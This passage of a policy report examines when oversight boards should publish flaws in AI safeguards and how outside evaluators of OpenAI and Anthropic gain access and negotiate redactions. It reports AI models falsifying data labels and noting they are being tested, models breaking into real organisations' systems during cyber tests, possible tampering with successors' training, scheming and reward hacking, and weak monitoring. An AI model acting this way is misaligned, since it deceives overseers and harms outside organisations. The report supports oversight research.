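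No AI security board appears to publish how often its non-binding recommendations are carried out. The closest evidence for OpenAI's SSC is Kolter's testimony about two formal delays, which doesn't include the total number of requests or how management handled the others. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members before it could check whether the advice it gave after the Microsoft hack was followed. Press accounts of the White House accord don't mention any requirement to publish how many problems the companies fixed.

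A useful count for an AI board would show how many recommendations it made, how many the company carried out, how many it refused, and who checked. Advice to delay or restrict a model should be counted separately, because the drug committees' record suggests that an overall rate will hide refusals of such advice. The count could also sort recommendations by rough cost and show how long each has been open. None of this would require describing a weakness that the company had not yet fixed.

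## When publishing a weakness helps defenders more than attackers

A board will eventually have a finding that would help an attacker, such as the hidden-text variant that the invented company's tester found on the last afternoon. Cryptographers have argued about what to reveal since at least 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but if its security depends on keeping the cipher's design secret, it has to design a new cipher and teach it to everyone once the enemy captures a single manual.

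A board can apply the principle to safeguards. If management won't publish even a general description of a filter because attackers would then beat it, the board can conclude that the filter is weak. Secrecy may still help a little, as it did for one of the hidden checks that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

But Kerckhoffs's principle covers designs, not unrepaired faults. Publishing a fault before anyone has repaired it doesn't make the system stronger. A company can describe how its filter works and still sensibly wait until a fix is ready before revealing a sentence that gets past it.

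### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when programmers are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right. His 2004 model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, has two variables: how much attackers learn from a disclosure that they wouldn't have found out anyway, and how much it helps defenders to repair a flaw or learn that it exists.

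Disclosure is better than secrecy when it helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, which is what open-source programmers usually assume. Secrecy is better when disclosure would help attackers a lot and defenders very little, as with a map of a minefield. Information that helps neither side much is in effect already public. The difficult case is when disclosure would help both sides a lot, because defenders then have to share the information with one another without revealing it to attackers. Most unrepaired flaws in AI safeguards are of this kind.

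Secrecy also works better against a first attack than a repeated one. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but survivors walk round it and can tell everyone else where it is. A filter on a public AI model is like that pit, because anyone can test it thousands of times at very little cost. By contrast, an intruder can walk past a hidden camera repeatedly and learn nothing. A company therefore has a better reason to hide what triggers its monitoring than how its filter works, provided it doesn't reveal the trigger by blocking accounts as soon as they set it off.

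Swire expected companies with market power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no competition. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats commercial advantage as a separate motive for secrecy. An AI company that asks its board to withhold ten pages may have both motives, and the directors will find it hard to tell which pages it wants to keep from attackers and which from rivals.

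### Why AI research may be a worse case for openness

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also drew on ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

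*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that both sides of the debate relied too heavily on the comparison with software. In its account, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it gain the most. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a solution exists, how many more people will look for one after publication, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

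Publishing a weakness is more likely to help defenders when the weakness is in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers may install it automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

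Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI is often more like the locks, because it exploits how people normally deal with one another. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a voice they recognise. Detection tools may not solve the problem, since attackers can train their systems to evade a published detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

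The argument was about research and whole models, so it applies less to a flaw in the safeguards of a model that customers use over the internet, because its owner can change it for everyone overnight. It is much stronger for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that out of the decision, since every team could use it to excuse publishing.

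### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The expected harm from a flaw is

rate of exploitation × time until repair × harm per use.

Publishing a flaw raises the rate of attacks, because more people know about it, and usually shortens the time until it is fixed, because the owner is under pressure and outsiders can help. The board should publish if the attack rate multiplied by the time to a fix is lower with publication than without it.

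Suppose each use of a flaw does 1 unit of harm, whether or not the board has published it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, attackers who find it independently use it 0.02 times a week, and the company takes 52 weeks to repair it, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 52 = 1.04. If the board publishes, attackers use the flaw 0.2 times a week but the company repairs it in 3 weeks, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the board should publish. But if the repair takes 20 weeks even after publication, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the board should wait.

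The break-even point is 5.2 weeks. In general, if publication makes exploitation ten times as frequent, it helps defenders more than attackers only if it also makes the repair more than ten times as fast.

The board can often do better than either choice by setting a deadline. If the company knows the flaw will become public in 8 weeks and repairs it by then, the expected harm is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. But if the company misses the deadline and needs another 12 weeks after publication, the expected harm is 0.16 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.56, which is worse than a year of silence. The board should therefore find out whether the engineers can meet the deadline before it threatens to publish.

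More capable AI could change the answer by helping attackers find secret flaws. If the rate under secrecy rises to 0.1 a week, the harm from a year of secrecy totals 5.2, and publication becomes the better choice even if the repair takes 20 weeks. However, the same tools may also help attackers exploit published flaws. If both rates rise fivefold, both options lead to five times the harm and the better choice stays the same.

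Exploitation can also rise by far more than ten times. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study of 18 flaws that attackers were using before disclosure, in which attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 afterwards. Many of those attacks may have hit computers that already had the patch, but an increase anywhere near that size would outweigh any plausible gain in repair time.

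### Repairing a trained model

Engineers can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to specific lines of code, but a trained model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document comes from billions of weights. Developers mostly have to train the model further and test whether the behaviour has gone. The new training may stop the known attack but leave a close variant working, as Nasr and colleagues found when they retested one such defence.

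Some weaknesses can be fixed quickly. OpenAI took about two weeks to fix the biological weakness that SecureBio reported, at least as measured by the same test, and a company can add a filter faster than it can retrain a model. Before choosing a publication date, the board needs to know whether the engineers have removed the behaviour or only blocked one way of triggering it.

A flaw in one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, as many of the attacks in the large 2025 competition did. Publishing the flaw alerts companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it also exposes the customers of whichever company is slowest to respond. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), there is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when their models could plausibly share the weakness. In the illustration, the company that found the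 hidden-text variant might fix its own model in 3 weeks while a rival that nobody told stays exposed for a year.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts only attacks, but publication also lets outsiders judge the company and its board. Keeping the hidden-text flaw secret protects customers from attackers, but it also shields negligent managers from those customers, because nobody outside the company can ask why the repair took 52 weeks, whether the board pressed for it, or whether management sold the model to a second utility in the meantime.

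Even the software industry, with decades of experience, publishes little of what outsiders would need to judge negligence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined open, machine-readable records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. The records gave a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws but a patch date for only 15.7%. None showed when the vendor received or acknowledged the report, so outsiders cannot tell from these records whether a vendor acted on a warning the next day or six months later.

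After an AI company fixes a flaw, it could publish the dates when it learned of the flaw, told the board and finished the fix.

### Between full openness and full secrecy

| Option | Who is served | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Researchers, customers and rival companies, as well as attackers | Nobody |
| Publish in full after a delay | The owner, who gets time for a repair, and later everyone | Customers, and rivals with the same flaw, until the delay ends |
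| Publish a summary without the method | Customers and investors, who learn that a problem exists | Researchers who want to check the claim |
| Share with affected companies | Companies on the list, and their customers | Companies left off the list, independent researchers and the public |
| Tell a cleared board or a regulator | Officials or directors who may be able to order a repair | Everyone else, including rivals with the same flaw |
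| Tell nobody outside management | Management | Everyone else, including the directors |

A board can combine these options, as the one that watched Huawei did with its public conclusions and confidential technical findings.

#### Shorter delays

Software researchers commonly give the owner of a flawed product 90 days before they publish the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cut this to 30 days for serious flaws that the company finds in other people's software and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The limit for a flaw already under attack stays at seven days. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available. Owners of critical infrastructure and others who can't repair a system that quickly can agree on a different schedule.

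Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. In a recent case that supports this, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw.

Disclosure deadlines can be hard to keep. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, which was past the limit in its own policy. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

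#### Summaries that give too much away

Describing a weakness without explaining how to exploit it used to be an attractive compromise, but AI agents have made it riskier. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before a public patch was available. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI similarly warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" when it proposed a plan for handling critical flaws.

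The programmer's example concerned open-source software, whose code an agent can search. An attacker can't read a closed model's weights but can send the model thousands of test documents, so a hint might be enough to find a flaw there too. A board that wants to publish before the flaws are fixed could report how many remain, how severe they are and the deadline for fixing them, without saying where they are.

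#### Deciding who hears first

OpenAI's plan has five stages. The people who maintain the software first confirm the flaw and build a fix with researchers. Organisations that need time to protect many users are then told early, and responders bring in governments after that. The maintainers tell more organisations once the response plan is settled, and everyone gets guidance after the patch comes out. OpenAI would choose early recipients by their role in protecting users, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret, but the maintainers would make the final decision.

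An AI company could use much the same order for a flaw in its own model, but the affected organisations would include its competitors, and the company, as maintainer, would decide when to tell them. An outside coordinator would be better placed to make that decision.

Project Glasswing provides the best recent evidence on limited access, although Anthropic shared a model that finds flaws rather than a list of flaws. From April 2026, the project gave large US firms early access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms mainly with Chinese firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell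 by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

In a comparison with large non-Chinese firms, Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody exploited. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the patches.

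Giving only selected firms access to the model also affected people who didn't have it. Independent researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This shift probably helped some companies without the model. Chinese and Russian firms could not get access, and many of their customers are ordinary phone and computer users who had no part in the dispute between governments.

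#### Telling the state

China requires companies to report security flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix is available, or sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A regulator that receives reports this early can press for repairs and warn critical industries. But it also learns of flaws it could use to attack other countries' systems, and people outside the government can't check how it uses them.

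A board whose members hold security clearances is a smaller version of the same arrangement. It suits findings too dangerous to circulate, such as a way to get a model's help with a pathogen, but only if the board can order a repair. Otherwise, a few more people know about the flaw and it remains unfixed. Sharing also requires working channels, which the board that reviewed the bird-flu research lacked.

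### How disclosure affects repair times

Public disclosure seems to make software companies patch faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. This effect is large but well short of the tenfold improvement the illustration requires, which is a good argument for giving companies a deadline rather than publishing immediately.

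Companies also responded faster to flaws that went through CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Arora and colleagues suggested that its analysis and its contacts with companies might explain the difference. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a formal model from 2008, describes a useful role for such a body, which sets the protected period before disclosure and so influences how quickly and how well a company writes the patch.

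A board can put pressure on a company by revealing that a flaw exists. Publishing a working attack as well adds a lot of danger but little extra pressure. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without creating urgency among companies to fix the problem. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast software makers produced patches after a flaw became public.

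Repairs are often slow even after disclosure. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports that, in one set of 3,094 flaws, developers had not patched 26.4% within 30 days. Users then have to install the patch. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) reports that the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14% when attack code came out. The time measured in the illustration should therefore include the period until customers are protected, which may be weeks after the company announces a fix. A company that hosts its own model has an advantage because its customers don't have to install anything.

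AI has made the backlog worse. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that public disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration within a week, which suggested that the rush to install patches was breaking systems. A short deadline can produce a bad patch, and a utility may reasonably leave a known flaw in place for another two weeks rather than install an untested patch in its control room.

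### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Anyone outside a company who finds a flaw in its AI first needs somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly mentioned vulnerabilities in AI. A researcher who finds a way past a chatbot's safety training may not know whether the company considers it a security flaw, a content problem, or something it doesn't want reported.

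Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and someone whose finding affected several companies usually had to fill in a separate form for each. Their proposal, FLARE-AI, replaces these separate forms with one. It has six required fields, produces a machine-readable report, and can send that report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it.

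A central store of unrepaired AI flaws would be worth stealing, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports, and the person who files one decides who receives it. This protects the reports, but it also means no central body can see that ten people have reported the same flaw or that a developer has ignored it for a year. An oversight board could track some of this for its own company if it received a dated list of outside reports as well as the results of the company's own tests.

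### How far each side can press its case

Supporters of more openness can argue that secrecy is already failing. Models find the same flaws independently, attackers need only a hint, and secrecy most reliably keeps information from customers and rival companies. Disclosure makes owners respond faster, and Mosk found no sign that a large increase in disclosure led to more exploitation. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide too much, so a rule that favours publication would correct that bias.

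But nearly all of this evidence comes from software that somebody could patch. The firms Mosk studied had prepared fixes and employed large security teams. If developers can't reliably remove a flaw from a trained model, publishing it tells customers about a danger they can do little about and gives less skilled attackers a method they would never have found. Publishing by default after a verified repair, with a deadline the board can extend only if it records its reasons, would keep most of the benefits of openness while avoiding that harm.

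The case for secrecy is strongest when no repair is possible. In the illustration, the flaw then stays exploitable indefinitely whether or not it is published, so only the rates of exploitation matter, and secrecy is better even if it lowers the rate only slightly. If the flaw could help someone cause a pandemic, even one additional use might be unacceptable. A board that keeps the method secret can still decide to publish it later, but it cannot reverse publication.

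A company that hosts its own model can always take it offline, or switch off the dangerous feature, within minutes. If management tells the board that a flaw is too dangerous to publish and impossible to fix, that is also a good reason to withdraw the model. The directors should ask for the withdrawal before they agree to keep the flaw secret, and should also ask who will tell the other companies whose models have the same flaw.

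## What outside evaluators may see, publish and pass to a board

When management tells directors that a flaw is too dangerous to publish and impossible to fix, the directors need a second opinion from someone outside the company who has seen the same evidence. In 2026 the leading developers began giving outside evaluators access, under agreements about what they may see, publish and pass to the board. These agreements, and the redacted reports produced under them so far, show how companies balance openness against security in practice.

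### Why testing the finished model is not enough

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but has usually given them little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, a page that collects its findings, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. A board shown only the falsification rates could mistake the more than 200-fold drop for strong evidence of improved alignment.

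More days with the finished model would have helped evaluators only to a point. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, when a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Evaluators can't learn about these procedures by testing the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it would like to be hired for the work, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument.

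Preparing for an outside evaluator can expose problems before the evaluator has looked at anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious. Directors who had read in July that there were three incidents would have had no way to know that the first search was incomplete.

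Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside a company may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. A board can do most about the weight given to findings, because it can refuse to decide until it has read them.

### Four pilots inside OpenAI

The four organisations in OpenAI's first round of embedded assessments, which it announced on 16 November 2026, have quite different jobs.

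Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, which researchers call scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved partway through training, relevant training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports.

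METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and careless scoring can teach it to cheat. METR chooses what to investigate within that run, and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors as well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms at length.

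Goodfire's researchers specialise in interpretability, working out what a model is doing from its internal states. They will help to monitor and debug training, and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a board should not treat it as an independent opinion of management.

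Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest pilot and has published the most detailed terms. Its staff get six weeks on site from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring). They may use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company adequately manages an activity's risks.

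According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. It also approves each team member in advance and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to be able to keep out spies, but it could in principle use the same power to exclude a researcher known for asking awkward questions. The announcement doesn't mention any duty to explain a rejection.

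### Following a finding through Transluce's terms

Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches only half of the deceptive answers from a model the company already sells, and almost none from a model it uses only internally.

The team will first want to know why, and might ask for training records outside the original agreement. OpenAI decides whether to provide them. If it refuses, the investigation may end, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree to requests when refusing would look bad.

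Transluce then writes its report, over which it has editorial control, and sends it to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It might well ask Transluce to remove the wording of the test, which would be reasonable because a future model could learn to recognise a test published online. It might also ask Transluce to remove the evidence that the test catches only half of the deceptive answers, because that figure was not public either.

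The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, so in this example it couldn't publish the result for the in-house model, and readers would learn only about the less serious part of the problem.

If Transluce thinks OpenAI has gone too far, it takes the dispute to its contact at the company. The dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and the SSC. If that doesn't work, Transluce can raise its concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC also receives all the findings unredacted, including those on the in-house model.

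Transluce may tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. This right is valuable, but its limits are unclear. Transluce could say that it was unable to publish some of its results, but adding that those results are much worse might count as publishing a result about an internal-only model. If so, Transluce couldn't say it, and readers would have to guess how the unpublished results compare with the published ones.

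### The board as confidential reader

Sending the full report to the SSC is a sensible way to avoid choosing between publishing a weakness and hiding it. Unlike the bird-flu reviewers, Transluce already has a recipient that can act on the report. In the example, the SSC could require OpenAI to fix the test before using the in-house model for anything sensitive, without the public learning how the test failed.

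The public has to trust that the committee received everything, that a member with enough technical knowledge read it closely, and that the committee acted on it. Outsiders can't check any of this, and most of the committee's members also serve the corporation whose tests Transluce is examining. If the committee ignored a finding, Transluce would find it hard to complain, because it could not describe the finding.

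A short statement from the committee would reduce the problem. It could give the date the committee received the full report, confirm that a member compared it with the public version, and state whether the redactions make OpenAI look better than the evidence does. Apart from management and the evaluator, only the SSC will have both versions, so nobody else can offer readers this reassurance.

### The September pledge and the November agreements

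In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its dealings with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. They would check whether the evidence behind a safety case held up and whether staff had kept to the case's conditions. Before publication, companies would get time to fix what the assessors found and could request redactions. These conditions are ordinary in security research, but an employee with full access to the company's systems doesn't need them, so the pledge was already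 narrowing.

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four organisations' scopes were very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She argued that these conversations matter because "they help you find your blind spots." None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

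Apollo's rules for those conversations let its team talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem could hardly raise it with Apollo, although California's law gives the engineer an anonymous channel inside the company.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that nobody was checking a monitor's alarms in August, Apollo would need the company's confirmation or the logs before publishing that. This protects OpenAI from gossip and careless remarks, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm something embarrassing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits its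 conclusions.

OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Ahmad said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to follow Transluce's pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details.

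Both accounts can be true, since outsiders are getting material OpenAI never showed them before, but the arrangement is well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz takes about the same view. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but notes that it presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to deliver than what Altman pledged.

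### How Anthropic has carried out its pledge

Anthropic started sooner and gave evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. The METR team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

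The publication terms are also better. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified.

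| Agreement | Access | What the company may have removed | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
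| Anthropic and METR, as announced in October | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

These terms differ greatly from those earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which Anthropic then planned to change. METR published its original review beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how a review can change before publication. Any evaluator could use this simple method, provided the company lets it publish the first version.

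#### What METR saw in October that the public did not

The first test came within a week, although under the old terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and partly because the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

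Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or on Anthropic's success in training the models to behave. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

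This is the clearest case so far of redaction changing what a careful reader would conclude. Someone who read only the public report could reasonably have trusted the monitoring more than METR did after seeing everything. Anthropic may have had an excellent reason to withhold the examples, because a list of what monitors miss is useful to an attacker and perhaps to a model. But the passages it had reason to withhold also contained the bad news about the monitoring. A board in this position should ask for a statement of the conclusion that reveals no sensitive details, such as "the withheld examples weaken our case", and ask management to publish it.

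Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and details during the company's check, but no conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had worked from the risk report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Because Anthropic chose not to block or redact the review, the public learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

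#### What Anthropic redacted in November

Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators had extensive non-public data and could share their broadest conclusions about risk without restriction.

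METR was allowed to say so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers can't test whether METR chose the right one. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public has to judge this serious disagreement largely on METR's reputation.

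Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work may have begun under an older agreement. If the same right applies to later reports, Anthropic will have kept its pledge on access but not on publication.

A reasonable argument for these redactions is that a rival that learned exactly how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research might go faster too, which most people who worry about AI safety would dislike. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. The company's directors could ask METR privately which redactions it thought unnecessary.

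### What the law requires of a redacted report

When California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a document, such as its safety framework or the transparency report for a new model, the developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

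Readers can therefore roughly distinguish a passage that would help an attacker from one that would help a competitor. The five-year rule matters more after an accident. If a company had cut a warning from its published report, the attorney general could ask for the original and compare the two. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so a company that redacted every unfavourable finding would be taking a legal risk.

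However, the rule covers documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. Transluce owns its report, and a contract governs it. OpenAI may ask Transluce to cut any non-public information, which is a wider right than the statute gives OpenAI over its own documents. Transluce's published terms don't mention any duty for OpenAI to justify each request. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require it to hire any. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen the law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

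The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence, the access it needs and what it must be free to disclose. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under in its pilot at OpenAI, though the pilot may not meet every condition in the standard. If two evaluators report against the same standard, a board can compare their working conditions before reading their conclusions and see, for example, that only one had the training records.

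A voluntary minimum standard depends on evaluators' willingness to turn down work that doesn't meet it, and an evaluator that insists on the standard can lose a contract to one that doesn't. Evaluators do sometimes decline to give an opinion, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it provided no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Three dismissals and the limits of sharing

Access agreements cover what outside evaluators may do, but the company's employees also need to know what they may tell those evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about this. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an effort to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped lead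 OpenAI's work on safety cases.

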